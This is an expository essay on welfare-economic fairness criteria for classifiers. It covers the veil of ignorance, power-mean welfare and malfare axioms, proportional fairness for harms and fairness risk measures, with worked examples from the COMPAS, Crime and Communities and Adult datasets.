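Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that maximin is irrational. In one of his examples, someone living in New York must choose between a tedious job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which they can take only if they fly there the next day. Maximin requires them to turn down the Chicago job because the plane might crash, however unlikely that is. In another, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient would recover fully, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Giving priority to the worst off means treating the cancer patient.

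Rawls agreed that maximin is usually a bad rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it reasonable when the probabilities are unknown or very uncertain, the guaranteed minimum is acceptable and gains above it matter little, and every other option could turn out intolerably. He later said the conditions about outcomes matter more than the one about probabilities. Model D doesn't seem to meet them, since its worst outcome is only 0.02 below what A guarantees. Rawls's argument therefore gives no strong reason to choose A over D. It would be stronger if a wrong prediction could keep an innocent person in jail.

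The veil for a classifier also hides much less than the one Rawls described. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, observes that people in a dataset may already share a disadvantage, such as having to apply for a high-interest loan. Imagining yourself as a random applicant doesn't tell you whether it is fair that these people need such loans, or whether they have the liberties and opportunities Rawls wanted to secure first.

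Mongin questions two further steps in the argument from the veil. The first is the move from ignorance to an equal chance of each position, which needs an extra principle that possibilities are equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. This is less of a problem for a classifier, because the average over a dataset is the expected utility of a person picked from it at random. The second step, which is harder to defend, is the assumption that everyone has the same attitude to risk. Vickrey's version needs this assumption, and Heidari and colleagues make it for simplicity. But a cautious person and a bold one might choose different models from behind the same veil, and the argument gives no basis for deciding whose attitude should count.

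Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, derive Harsanyi's and Rawls's criteria from one formula. They apply an increasing function φ to each possible person's utility and average the results. If φ is linear, this gives Harsanyi's mean. If φ is concave, a gain counts for more when utility is low. In the limit of infinite risk aversion, only the worst-off person counts, which is Rawls's criterion.

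They also adapt the veil to groups by imagining two lotteries, one that decides your group and another that decides everything else about you. You can then be averse to the risk of landing in a badly treated group but neutral about the risks within each group. If so, you take each group's expected utility first, then apply φ to it.

### From four axioms to a sum

Another argument for adding up transformed benefits doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to risk. Heidari and colleagues require a ranking of benefit vectors to satisfy monotonicity, symmetry and independence of unconcerned agents. They also assume continuity, which means that if one vector is strictly better than another, a small enough change in either will not reverse the ranking. If there are at least three people, these axioms imply that there is an increasing function w for which the better vector always has the larger sum w(b₁)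 + w(b₂) + … + w(bₙ).

To see how to construct w, suppose that a designer considers (9, 1) exactly as good as (4, 4). By independence, this is true whatever benefits other people have. Raising one person from 4 to 9 makes up for lowering another from 4 to 1, so the steps from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 9 are worth the same, and we can set w(1) = 1, w(4) = 2 and w(9) = 3. If the designer also considers (16, 1) as good as (9, 4), then the step from 9 to 16 is worth the same as the step from 1 to 4, so w(16) = 4.

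These values must also give the right answer in comparisons that we didn't use to define them. For example, w(16) + w(4) and w(9) + w(9) are both 6, so (16, 4) has to be as good as (9, 9). We can prove this by adding a third person.

1. Start with (16, 4, 1). The second person is unconcerned if we replace the 16 and the 1 with 9 and 4, so (9, 4, 4) is equally good.
2. The first person is unconcerned if we now replace 4 and 4 with 9 and 1, so (9, 9, 1) is equally good too.
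3. The third person has 1 in both (16, 4, 1) and (9, 9, 1). By independence, (16, 4) is as good as (9, 9) whatever that person has.

Continuity lets us divide the steps as finely as we like, which fills in the values of w between 1, 4, 9 and 16. Symmetry makes w the same function for everybody, and monotonicity makes it increasing.

With only two people, the result can fail. Suppose a rule adds the two benefits but counts the lower one twice. It is continuous, monotonic and symmetric, and it satisfies independence because when one person's benefit is the same under both options, only the other person's can affect the ranking. Under this rule, (4, 1) ties with (2, 2) at 6, and (6, 1) ties with (4, 2) at 8. If the rule were equivalent to a sum of the same function of each person's benefit, these ties would imply that (6, 2) ties with (4, 4), but they score 10 and 12.

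Heidari and colleagues don't mention the minimum of three. The minimum makes no difference for a dataset of thousands of people, but it matters if you apply the theorem to the average benefits of two groups, such as men and women. You would then need a stronger axiom to justify using a sum.

### From a sum to a power

Independence of common scale means that multiplying all benefits by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose a small gain counts half as much for someone with a benefit of 2 as for someone with 1. If we double all benefits, the trade-off between these two people must stay the same, so a small gain for someone with 4 counts half as much as for someone with 2, and therefore a quarter as much as for someone with 1. By the same reasoning, it counts an eighth as much for someone with 8.

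Doubling a person's benefit b must multiply the value of a small gain by the same factor from any starting point, and the same goes for tripling or any other multiple. The value of a small gain is therefore proportional to b^(p−1) for some number p. This value is the slope of w, so integrating it gives w.

| Value of a small gain when the benefit doubles | Exponent p | w(b) |
|---|---|---|
| stays the same | 1 | b |
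| falls to 0.71 of what it was | 1/2 | √b |
| halves | 0 | ln b |
| falls to a quarter | −1 | −1/b |

The general rule, known as the Debreu-Gorman theorem, is that w(b) is b^p for positive p, ln b for p = 0, and −b^p for negative p, where the minus sign keeps w increasing. The argument above assumes that w has a slope everywhere, but a longer proof needs only continuity.

The transfer principle requires the exponent p to be less than 1, because a small transfer to a worse-off person raises the welfare sum only if gains count for more at lower benefits. At p = 1, the welfare sum is the plain sum of benefits, which a transfer leaves unchanged, so it satisfies only the weak version of the principle. When p is greater than 1, transfers to the worse off lower the welfare sum.

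Heidari and colleagues concentrate on values of the exponent p between 0 and 1, though the axioms also allow zero and negative values. Their restriction has a practical advantage. If a wrongly refused applicant has a benefit of 0 and p is zero or negative, a single wrongful refusal makes the sum minus infinity, so all classifiers that make this mistake rank equally last.

As p falls towards minus infinity, the ranking approaches leximin, which refines maximin by comparing the second worst-off people when the worst-off tie. Leximin satisfies all the axioms here except continuity. It ranks (1 + ε, 2) above (1, 10) for every ε > 0, but ranks (1, 10) above (1, 2). So anyone who gives absolute priority to the worst off and accepts the other axioms has to reject continuity. Harsanyi uses the Chicago flight to make a related complaint, that maximin lets a tiny probability determine the whole decision.

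### Comparing the models

Taking the p-th root of the average gives a power mean, which leaves the ranking unchanged and has the same units as the benefits. At p = 1/2, a person behind the veil would be indifferent between being a random person under D and receiving a benefit of 0.99 for certain. The table includes the example's other two models, B and C.

| Model | Benefits | Mean | Generalized entropy (α = 2) | Power mean (p = 1/2) |
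|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.78 |
| C | 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1, 1.3 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.99 |

The welfare measure and the inequality index both rank A above B and C above D. The means are equal within each pair, so the models differ only in how evenly they spread benefits. Heidari and colleagues prove that for a fixed mean, their measure always gives the same ranking as the Atkinson index with a matching parameter. The two measures rank A and D, whose means differ, differently. The inequality index also ties A with C, although everyone is better off under C.

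You would need extreme risk aversion to choose A over D. The power mean for D stays above 0.8 until p falls below about −64, where a small gain for the person with 0.78 counts roughly 11,000 times as much as the same gain for the person with 0.9. The preference for D therefore doesn't depend on choosing p precisely, though it would if the worst-off person lost more. If that person had 0.4 under D instead of 0.78, you would choose A at any p below about −0.8.

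### Welfare as a training constraint

Heidari and colleagues train models by minimising the loss while keeping the average utility at or above a chosen floor, τ. In linear regression, the prediction is a weighted sum θ·x of a person's features, and the problem is to

minimise Σ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)² subject to (1/n) Σ (θ·xᵢ − yᵢ + 1)^p ≥ τ.

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and standard algorithms can find it efficiently. The squared loss is convex in the weights θ. Each benefit is linear in θ, and raising it to a power between 0 and 1 gives a concave function, so the average utility is also concave. Therefore, if two sets of weights both meet the floor, any weighted average of them does too.

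Convexity is a smaller advantage over inequality measures than Heidari and colleagues suggest, because an upper limit on generalized entropy with α = 2 is also a convex constraint in linear regression. The limit keeps the standard deviation of benefits below a fixed multiple of their mean, and the standard deviation is convex in the benefits while the mean is linear.

Classification is harder because the prediction jumps from −1 to 1 as the score θ·x crosses zero. In the constraint, Heidari and colleagues replace the prediction with the score divided by 5. They also fix the length of θ at 1, because otherwise the algorithm could raise the measured benefit by lengthening θ without changing any decisions.

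As a result, the floor applies to a substitute for the real benefits. A defendant who would not reoffend and whose scaled score is 0.1 is assigned a benefit of 0.55 in the constraint, even though the classifier gives them the favourable label and their real benefit is 1. Fixing the length of θ makes the problem non-convex, because the allowed weights form the surface of a sphere, and the average of two different points on that surface lies inside the sphere. The guarantee of an exact solution therefore covers the regression problem but not the classification problem as stated.

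### The COMPAS and Crime and Communities experiments

For classification, Heidari and colleagues used COMPAS data on 5,278 black and white defendants, with "will not reoffend" as the favourable label. The benefit was 0 for a defendant wrongly given the unfavourable label, 1 for one labelled correctly, and 1.5 for one wrongly given the favourable label. For regression, they used Crime and Communities, a dataset of 1,994 observations of American communities and their violent crime rates. They rescaled and reversed the crime rates so that higher numbers were better, and used the benefit function ŷ − y + 1. The protected group was communities where most residents were not white.

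They first ranked five ordinary classifiers on COMPAS by welfare and by the Atkinson index, at p = 0.8. Both measures gave the same order. The mean benefits ranged only from 0.89 to 0.97, so this was a weak test of whether the measures differ in practice.

They then raised the welfare floor in steps. Accuracy fell on both datasets, more so at lower values of p. Inequality of benefits also fell. On COMPAS, the gaps between black and white defendants in false negative rate, false positive rate and how often they got the favourable label all shrank to zero. The weight on being male changed from negative to positive.

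The gaps reached zero because the classifier ended up giving everyone the favourable label, which makes the false negative rate 0% and the false positive rate 100% in every group. This doesn't show that the method found a fairer way to tell defendants apart. Lowering the threshold for the favourable label would eventually produce the same result. Heidari and colleagues don't compare the two methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether a welfare floor narrows the gaps with less loss of accuracy.

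On Crime and Communities, the difference between the groups' mean predictions fell at first and then rose again. Heidari and colleagues attribute this to the intercept, the constant that a linear model adds to every prediction. They prove that if a linear model can predict the labels perfectly, the best way to meet a floor τ above 1 is to add τ^(1/p) − 1 to everyone's prediction. With p = 1/2 and τ = 1.1, that is 0.21. Adding this constant raises everyone's benefit but doesn't change the difference between the groups.

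The gap in overestimates between the two kinds of community narrowed but never closed, while the gap in underestimates fell to zero. The gap in underestimates disappears once the model predicts at least the true value for everyone, because it then makes no underestimates.

### Why accepting everyone gives the highest welfare

Heidari and colleagues show that without any constraint on accuracy, welfare is highest when everyone gets the favourable label, even if a perfect classifier is available. A perfect classifier gives everyone a benefit of 1, but the benefit function gives more than 1 to people who get a favourable label they don't deserve, and by monotonicity this extra benefit raises welfare. A floor above 1 would therefore rule out a perfect classifier.

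In the earlier example, 100 loan applicants look identical to the bank, and 10 of them would repay. With benefits of 0, 1 and 2 and p = 1/2, the power mean is 0.81 if the bank refuses everyone and 1.88 if it accepts everyone, even though accepting everyone is the right decision for only 10 applicants. The inequality index also ranks accepting everyone above refusing everyone, but unlike the power mean, it would rank a perfect classifier higher still if one existed.

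Changing p doesn't help, because an undeserved favourable label never lowers welfare. With only three possible benefits, the exponent just sets how many undeserved favourable labels offset one wrongful unfavourable label. In the COMPAS experiment, the average utility equals 1, minus the share of defendants who wrongly get the unfavourable label, plus (1.5^p − 1) times the share who wrongly get the favourable one. The number needed to offset one wrongful unfavourable label is therefore 2 at p = 1, 2.6 at p = 0.8 and 4.4 at p = 1/2.

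Heidari and colleagues deal with this by minimising the loss subject to a floor on welfare. They describe their measure as relative, meaning it can compare two models but has no value that represents perfect fairness. The designer has to pick a floor that balances welfare against accuracy. This is workable, but it weakens the original claim. If the fairest model is the one a person behind the veil would choose, and that person cares only about their own benefit, then the fairest model accepts everyone. The floor is a compromise between that person's interests and somebody else's, and the axioms don't determine where to set it.

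The best defence is probably that the people behind the veil should include everyone whom the decisions affect. Heidari and colleagues note that releasing a high-risk defendant benefits the defendant but harms society, and they deliberately measure only the effect on the defendant. Someone who might turn out to be a victim of crime or a saver at the bank would not choose to release every defendant or lend to every applicant. The accuracy objective represents these other people's interests only roughly, since it doesn't measure how much any of them would lose.

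The problem also disappears if the number of favourable labels is fixed. Suppose a bank has money for exactly 40 loans. Each extra loan to someone who would not repay then means refusing one more person who would, which changes their benefits from 1 each to 2 and 0. The total stays the same but the spread grows, so at any p between 0 and 1, welfare is highest when the bank makes as few mistakes as possible. With this benefit function, welfare and accuracy therefore conflict only over how many people to accept.

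Rigobon avoids the problem by treating the prediction loss ℓ as the harm a person suffers. A prediction that is too generous then counts as harmful too, and a perfect classifier achieves the highest welfare. He can therefore optimise welfare directly, without a separate accuracy objective. His model minimises (1/λ) ln[(1/n) Σ e^(λℓᵢ)], which approaches the average loss as λ falls to zero and the largest individual loss as λ grows.

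This formula violates independence of common scale. At λ = 1 it ranks losses of (2, 2) as better than (0, 3), but dividing all the losses by ten reverses the ranking. Adding the same amount to every loss never changes a ranking.

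## Malfare: aggregating losses instead of utilities

Like Rigobon, Cousins works directly with losses, but keeps independence of common scale. The result is the family of malfare functions, which combine the groups' risks into one number to minimise.

Cousins starts from the fact that machine learning algorithms minimise losses, while welfare functions from economics take utilities. Nearly all welfare functions need utilities of zero or more (a negative utility has no real square root, for example), so a designer who wants to maximise welfare must first turn losses into non-negative utilities. If each mistake has a loss of 1, the obvious utility is 1 minus the loss, which counts correct predictions, but 2 minus the loss and 10 minus the loss are also never negative. Cousins argues that no conversion is clearly neutral.

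Subtracting a loss from a constant doesn't work when the loss has no upper bound, because a bad enough prediction gets a negative utility whatever the constant is. This rules out squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss in logistic regression, which grows without limit as the probability the model gives the true label approaches zero.

### Axioms for combining group risks

Malfare depends on each group's risk and on weights that add up to 1, usually the groups' shares of the population. The argument for weighting groups by size is that splitting a group into two subgroups with the same risk then leaves malfare unchanged. If every group had the same weight, splitting a group in two could double its influence. Cousins concedes that weighting by size may look like the opposite of fairness.

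A malfare function has to satisfy eight axioms, three of which are new.

- **Monotonicity.** Malfare rises if one group's risk rises and no other group's risk falls.
- **Weighted symmetry.** Only the risks and their weights count. Replacing a group that has a weight of 0.4 with two groups that have weights of 0.2 and the same risk makes no difference.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in risks or weights never make malfare jump.
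- **Independence of unconcerned agents**, as for welfare.
- **Independence of common scale**, as for welfare.
- **Multiplicative linearity (new).** Doubling every group's risk doubles malfare, and the same goes for any other multiple.
- **Unit scale (new).** If every group's risk is 1, malfare is 1.
- **Reversed transfer principle (new).** If the average risk stays the same and every group's risk moves closer to it, malfare does not rise.

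Multiplicative linearity implies independence of common scale, so the list doesn't meet Thomson's standard that no axiom should follow from the others. Dropping independence of common scale would fix this without changing any result.

An earlier draft of the paper required only that malfare stay the same when the groups swap labels. In the published version, Cousins replaced this requirement with weighted symmetry, a stronger axiom. The Debreu-Gorman theorem needs at least three groups, but weighted symmetry also lets it cover two, because splitting one of them in half gives three groups with the same malfare.

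The reversed transfer principle is too strong as Cousins words it. It depends only on each group's distance from the average, so it treats risks of (3, 3, 9) and (7, 7, 1) as equally good, since the distances from the average of 5 are 2, 2 and 4 in both cases. Among power means with p of at least 1, only p = 1 and p = 2 give these two sets of risks the same value. Requiring that no group crosses the average removes the problem, and the results below assume this condition.

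### From the axioms to the power mean

The Debreu-Gorman theorem implies that malfare is F(Σ wᵢ f(rᵢ)), where rᵢ is the risk of group i, wᵢ is its weight, and f is a power or a logarithm. The theorem allows F to be any increasing function, but the two scaling axioms determine it in three steps.

1. Suppose every group has the same risk, r. By unit scale and multiplicative linearity, malfare is r.
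2. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted sum is f(r) and malfare is F(f(r)).
3. F(f(r)) therefore equals r for every r, which means that F reverses f. If f raises risks to the power p, F takes the p-th root.

Malfare is therefore the power mean

M(r) = (Σ wᵢ rᵢ^p)^(1/p).

Both scaling axioms are needed to single out the power means. Twice a power mean satisfies multiplicative linearity but not unit scale. The square of the power mean with p = 2 satisfies unit scale but not multiplicative linearity, because doubling the risks quadruples its value.

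The reversed transfer principle then restricts p. Suppose two equally large groups have risks of 0.1 and 0.3, and a new model gives both a risk of 0.2. At p = 2, the power mean falls from 0.224 to 0.2, as the principle requires. At p = 1/2, it rises from 0.187 to 0.2, so minimising it would favour the unequal model. In general, equalising risks never raises the power mean if p ≥ 1, because x^p is then convex. A fair welfare function requires p ≤ 1, so only the ordinary average, p = 1, is both a fair welfare function and a fair malfare function.

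Higher values of p give more priority to groups with high risks. For two equally large groups with risks of 0.10 and 0.40, a small reduction in risk counts four times as much for the group at 0.40 when p = 2, and 16 times as much when p = 3. As p grows without limit, malfare approaches the highest group risk, and minimising it becomes minimax fairness.

The minimax rule isn't on the theorem's list, because it violates monotonicity. If risks go from (0.1, 0.4) to (0.3, 0.4), one group is worse off but the maximum is the same. It also violates independence of unconcerned agents, since these two vectors tie, but if the second group's risk is 0 in both, the rule prefers (0.1, 0) to (0.3, 0). A designer can approximate minimax with a large p. At p = 32, malfare is at least about 87% of the worst group's risk, even if that group is only 1% of the population.

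Malfare is also related to the inequality indices. Cousins shows that a power mean equals the ordinary mean multiplied by 1 minus an Atkinson index, and notes that generalized entropy is similarly related to the power mean. At p = 2, malfare is the average risk multiplied by √(1 + 2E), where E is generalized entropy at α = 2, applied to the groups' risks. If all groups have the same risk, E is 0 and malfare equals the average risk. Otherwise malfare exceeds the average by a percentage that depends on how unequal the risks are. Unlike an inequality index, malfare can't fall when a group's risk rises, so equalizing risks by making some groups worse off never improves it.

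### What the scaling axioms are for

Instead of the two scaling axioms, economists often assume additive separability, which requires the aggregate to be a weighted sum with one term per group. For malfare, this means dropping the root and using Σ wᵢ rᵢ^p. The root doesn't change rankings, so a designer who found the exact minimum would get the same model from either version. Malfare's moral content therefore comes from the other axioms.

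The power mean and the sum can take very different values. If two equally large groups have risks of 0.10 and 0.40, the power mean rises from 0.29 at p = 2 to 0.39 at p = 32, while the sum falls from 0.085 to about 10⁻¹³. If both groups had a risk of 2, the power mean would be 2 at every p, but the sum at p = 32 would be about 4.3 billion. A guarantee of estimating malfare to within 0.01 is therefore meaningful for the power mean at any p, but usually trivial or unachievable for the sum when p is large. Cousins's theory of learning from limited data, in the second half of the paper, requires such guarantees to hold for every p at once.

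Additive separability also does not fix the zero or the unit of the sum. Cousins shows that two further axioms can fix them. The first requires the aggregate to be 0 or minus infinity when every risk is 0, and the second requires it to be −1, 0 or 1 when every risk is 1. Cousins considers these axioms arbitrary and calls additive separability "heavy-handed". The criticism of additive separability is weaker than it sounds, because independence of unconcerned agents already forces the ranking to come from a sum, so any objection to treating groups separately applies to malfare too.

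### Why malfare is not welfare with the sign changed

Malfare and welfare can rank models differently when there are several groups. With only one group, the rankings would be the same, because maximising a number is the same as minimising its negative.

Suppose two groups are the same size. An uneven model misclassifies 10% of one group and 40% of the other, while an even model misclassifies 28% and 30%.

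| | Uneven model | Even model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 0.10, 0.40 | 0.28, 0.30 | |
| Malfare at p = 1 | 0.2500 | 0.2900 | Uneven |
| Malfare at p = 2 | 0.2915 | 0.2902 | Even |
| Accuracies | 0.90, 0.60 | 0.72, 0.70 | |
| Welfare at p = 0 (geometric mean) | 0.735 | 0.710 | Uneven |

In a December 2021 talk, Cousins paired malfare at exponent p with welfare at exponent 2 − p, which is equally far from 1 on the other side. Under this pairing, the geometric mean (exponent 0) is the natural welfare function to compare with malfare at p = 2. The paired malfare and welfare functions correspond exactly only at p = 1 and in the limit where only the worst-off group counts.

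A welfare function with a lower exponent does rank the even model higher. At p = −2, the accuracies give 0.706 for the uneven model and 0.710 for the even one. But welfare and malfare can disagree again if both models improve. Suppose all the error rates fall to a tenth of their values, giving (0.010, 0.040) for the uneven model and (0.028, 0.030) for the even one. Malfare at p = 2 also falls to a tenth of its value and still ranks the even model higher. The accuracies are now (0.990, 0.960) and (0.972, 0.970), and welfare at p = −2 ranks the uneven model higher. Welfare would rank the even model higher only if p were below about −35.

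Malfare and welfare disagree because malfare satisfies independence of common scale for error rates, while welfare satisfies it for accuracies. Error rates of 0.04 and 0.01 differ by a factor of four, but the corresponding accuracies of 0.96 and 0.99 differ by only about 3%, so malfare treats the groups as very unequal and welfare treats them as nearly equal. Choosing between the two therefore means deciding whether zero should stand for no mistakes or for no correct predictions.

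Accuracy is 1 minus the error rate, but the designer could subtract the error rate from another constant to get a utility. The next table shows scores for four constants. Each score is the constant minus the geometric mean of the resulting utilities, which puts it back in units of error, so lower is better.

| Constant | Uneven model | Even model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.290 | Even |
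| 1 | 0.265 | 0.290 | Uneven |
| 10 | 0.251 | 0.290 | Uneven |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.290 | Uneven |

As the constant grows, the scores approach the average error rates, 0.25 and 0.29. Cousins proves that this happens at every p. A power mean penalises differences relative to the size of the values, and subtracting the uneven model's error rates from 100 gives 99.9 and 99.6, which are almost the same in relative terms. If utilities have average m and variance v, their power mean is roughly m − (1 − p)v/(2m) when m is large, so the penalty for inequality shrinks towards zero as m grows. A designer who picked a very large constant to ensure that no utility was negative would therefore minimise the plain average loss, whatever p they had chosen.

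Cousins's result only covers conversions that multiply losses by one constant and add another. Other conversions can make malfare and welfare equivalent. For example, if a group with risk r has a utility of 1/r², maximising welfare at p = −1 gives the same ranking as minimising malfare at p = 2. Cousins excludes such conversions because, although the average loss in a sample is an unbiased estimate of a group's risk, applying a nonlinear conversion to that average generally gives a biased estimate of the group's utility.

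This reason matters for training, but welfare functions may still be able to express the moral view behind malfare. Cousins claims only that malfare is "significantly different" and suits tasks that start from a loss, not that it is the better concept. Welfare is more natural for reinforcement learning, where an algorithm maximises a reward.

### Training on malfare

A designer knows only a group's average loss in the training data, not its true risk. Cousins therefore proposes empirical malfare minimisation, which chooses the model with the lowest malfare on that data. At p = 1, with population shares as weights, this is ordinary training. For higher p it is often still practical. The power mean is convex in the risks when p is at least 1, so if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, malfare is too, and standard algorithms can find its minimum.

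This is different from giving some groups a larger fixed weight. In an example from Cousins, one group always wants prediction a and the other always wants prediction b. If everyone gets a, the risks are (0, 1) and malfare at p = 2 is 0.71. If half the people in each group get a and half get b, the risks are (0.5, 0.5) and malfare is 0.5. No fixed weights would single out the even split, because with unequal weights the best model gives everyone the prediction that the group with more weight wants, and with equal weights every model ties.

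### The Adult experiment

Cousins tested the method on the Adult dataset, using 90% of its 48,842 people for training and 10% for testing. The model was a linear support vector machine, which minimises the hinge loss. This loss is zero if a prediction is correct by a wide enough margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. The groups were five racial categories, weighted by their shares of the population. The model could not use race as a feature.

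High earners were much rarer in some groups than in others, so Cousins divided each group's risk by its share of people who earned at least $50,000 a year. This more than doubled the Black group's risk relative to the white group's.

| Group | Share of population | Share of high earners | Risk multiplied by | Training risk as p rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 85.43% | 25.4% | 3.9 | Mostly rises |
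| Black | 9.64% | 12.1% | 8.3 | Mostly falls |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 3.13% | 26.9% | 3.7 | Mostly rises |
| Native American | 0.96% | 11.7% | 8.5 | Mostly falls |
| Other | 0.84% | 12.3% | 8.1 | Mostly falls |

At p = 1, the white and Asian groups had low risks, and the Native American and "other" groups had high ones. Cousins raised p in stages to 32. At first the Black group improved most, because it had a high risk and was fairly large. The Native American group had an even higher risk, but it was so small that it carried little weight until p was large, and then it improved sharply. Malfare on the training data rose throughout, but a power mean of unequal risks always rises with p, so the rise doesn't mean that the models got worse.

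The gains were less reliable on the test data. Risk generally fell there too for the groups that had started with high risk, but the gap between training and test risk was large for the small groups and tended to widen as p rose. A high p makes the model depend heavily on a few hundred people, so it can fit their peculiarities instead of patterns that hold for the whole group. Cousins calls this "overfitting to fairness". The test results for the smallest groups are also uncertain, since a tenth of the Native American group is only about 47 people.

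The results depended heavily on the reweighting. When Cousins left the risks unweighted in a supplementary experiment, the groups with the highest risks were white people, Asian people and men. Raising p improved the model's training performance for these groups and made it significantly worse for the others. Cousins attributes the high risks to more homogeneous incomes within these groups, but the shares of high earners suggest the opposite. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is wrong for 25.4% of white people but only 12.1% of Black people, so white people are more evenly split between incomes above and below $50,000.

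Dividing by the share of high earners gives that model an error score of exactly 1 in every group. This adjustment may be sensible, but it is a choice about how to compare losses between groups, and here it determined which groups the method helped. Malfare removes the need to convert losses into utilities, but using it still requires deciding whether a loss of 0.2 in one group is as bad as a loss of 0.2 in another.

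### Proportional fairness for harms

A rule could avoid that decision if changing the units of one group's losses didn't affect its ranking of the options. For utilities, the Nash product has this property. It multiplies everyone's utilities together, so doubling one person's utility under every option doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. With equal weights, it ranks options the same way as the geometric mean, which is the power mean with p = 0.

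But p = 0 is outside the range for malfare, and minimising the product of losses gives absurd results. Risks of (0, 0.9) would count as better than (0.01, 0.01) because their product is 0. Maximising the product is no better, since it favours models that make more mistakes.

In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) look for a rule of this kind that does work for costs. They study decisions such as where to put a landfill, in which every option imposes costs on someone and the rule may choose between options at random. They don't discuss classifiers, but a random mixture of models fits their framework if each group is treated as one person whose cost is the group's risk.

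Their starting point is a condition called proportional fairness. Let cᵢ(x) be person i's expected cost under choice x, and let n be the number of people. Then x is proportionally fair if, for every alternative y,

(1/n) Σ cᵢ(y)/cᵢ(x) ≥ 1.

In other words, if we switch from x to any alternative, the average percentage change in people's costs is zero or positive. In the earlier example, switching from the even model to the uneven one cuts one group's error rate by 64% and raises the other's by 33%, an average fall of about 15%, so the even model isn't proportionally fair. Switching the other way raises one rate by 180% and lowers the other by 25%, an average rise, so the uneven model is proportionally fair. Malfare at p = 2 is lower for the even model, so the two criteria select different models.

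For utilities, the corresponding condition picks out exactly the options that maximise the Nash product, but for costs it admits too many options. When two people share one chore, an equal split is proportionally fair, but so is giving the whole chore to either person. Cookson and colleagues therefore consider only the choices under which everybody bears some cost. This refinement works well when, for each person, some option puts costs on that person alone, as in dividing chores. In other settings, there may be no choice that meets the refined condition, or the one that does may be strange.

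In one of their examples, two people have a loss of 1 under option A and none under option B, and the reverse is true for a third person. The refined rule picks A with probability 2/3, although most people are worse off under A. If k people object to A and one objects to B, the rule picks A with probability k/(k + 1), so a larger group is less likely to get the option it prefers. Minimising malfare at p = 2, with equal weights for everyone, instead gives A a probability of 1/(k + 1).

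Cookson and colleagues trace the problem to four axioms, which they adapt from earlier work by the economists Mariotti and Villar.

- **Cost consistency.** If two choices give everyone the same expected costs, the rule selects both or neither.
- **Weak symmetry.** If there is one option per person, and each option imposes a cost of 1 on that person and nothing on anyone else, the rule picks every option with the same probability.
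- **Scale-freeness.** Multiplying one person's costs by a positive constant makes no difference.
- **Lower contraction consistency.** If the range of possible costs shrinks but the selected costs are still possible, the rule still selects them.

The refined version of proportional fairness satisfies all four, and any rule that satisfies them must allow at least the same costs. But weak symmetry and lower contraction consistency already conflict with individual fair share, a very modest guarantee that caps each person's cost at what they would expect if they got their favourite option with probability 1/n and their worst option otherwise. Letting a randomly chosen person decide always meets this guarantee.

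The proof is short, and two people are enough to show how it works.

1. Suppose the options have costs of (1, 0) and (0, 1). By weak symmetry, the rule picks each with a probability of 1/2, so the expected costs are (0.5, 0.5).
2. Now suppose the options have costs of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5). Every outcome that is possible now was possible before, and (0.5, 0.5) is still available. By lower contraction consistency, the rule must pick it for certain.
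3. The second person's cost is now 0 at best and 0.5 at worst, so their fair share is at most 0.25. They get 0.5.

The same conflict arises with malfare. With equal weights and any p above 1, malfare satisfies weak symmetry, because it penalises unequal costs. It also satisfies lower contraction consistency, because an option that minimises a fixed function over a large set also minimises it over any smaller set that contains the option. Minimising malfare therefore can't guarantee individual fair share either. Whether that counts against malfare depends on what people are entitled to. A cost of 0.5 each looks fair if you compare the two people with each other, but the second person always gets their worst possible outcome.

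Cookson and colleagues give up lower contraction consistency. Their alternative rule subtracts each person's costs from the highest cost any option would impose on that person, and maximises the Nash product of the results. The rule guarantees individual fair share and doesn't depend on the units of anyone's costs. The subtraction is a version of the conversion that Cousins rejects, with a separate constant for each person.

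The drawback is that options nobody would choose can affect the outcome. Given the uneven and even models, the rule uses each half the time, so the two groups' average error rates are 0.19 and 0.35. Suppose a designer adds a third model with error rates of 0.90 and 0.40, which is no better than the other two for either group. The first group's highest possible error rate rises from 0.28 to 0.90, and the rule now always uses the even model. The rule can also give some people an unnecessarily large share when dividing chores, while the refined version of proportional fairness does well there. Cookson and colleagues leave open whether any natural rule works in both settings.

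## Fairness as a risk measure over group losses

Williamson and Menon also combine the groups' risks into one number to minimise, but they take their axioms from mathematical finance instead of welfare economics. A financial regulator has to summarise a distribution of possible losses in one number, and the average isn't enough because a portfolio with a small average loss can still ruin a bank.

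Williamson and Menon apply this idea to a classifier by drawing a group at random, with a probability equal to its share of the population. The risk of that group is then a random variable. If four equally large groups have error rates of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the variable equals 0.1 with a probability of one half, and 0.2 or 0.4 with a probability of one quarter each. Ordinary training minimises its expected value, which is 0.2 here. They define a classifier as perfectly fair if every group has the same risk, which makes the variable constant.

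### Seven axioms

A fairness risk measure R has to satisfy seven axioms.

- **Convexity.** If a designer uses each of two models half the time, the mixture never scores worse than the average of their two scores. The same goes for other mixtures.
- **Positive homogeneity.** This is multiplicative linearity under another name, and it means that the units of the loss make no difference to which model is best. Williamson and Menon consider this axiom desirable but not essential.
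- **Monotonicity.** If no group's risk rises, R doesn't rise.
- **Lower semicontinuity.** This is a technical condition on limits. If a series of models all score at most 0.3 and their group risks approach those of another model, that model also scores at most 0.3.
- **Translation invariance.** Adding 0.1 to every group's risk adds 0.1 to R. The reasoning is that this makes every group worse off but doesn't change the unfairness.
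- **Aversity.** R is greater than the average risk unless all groups have the same risk.
- **Law invariance.** This is weighted symmetry under another name, with the groups' probabilities as the weights.

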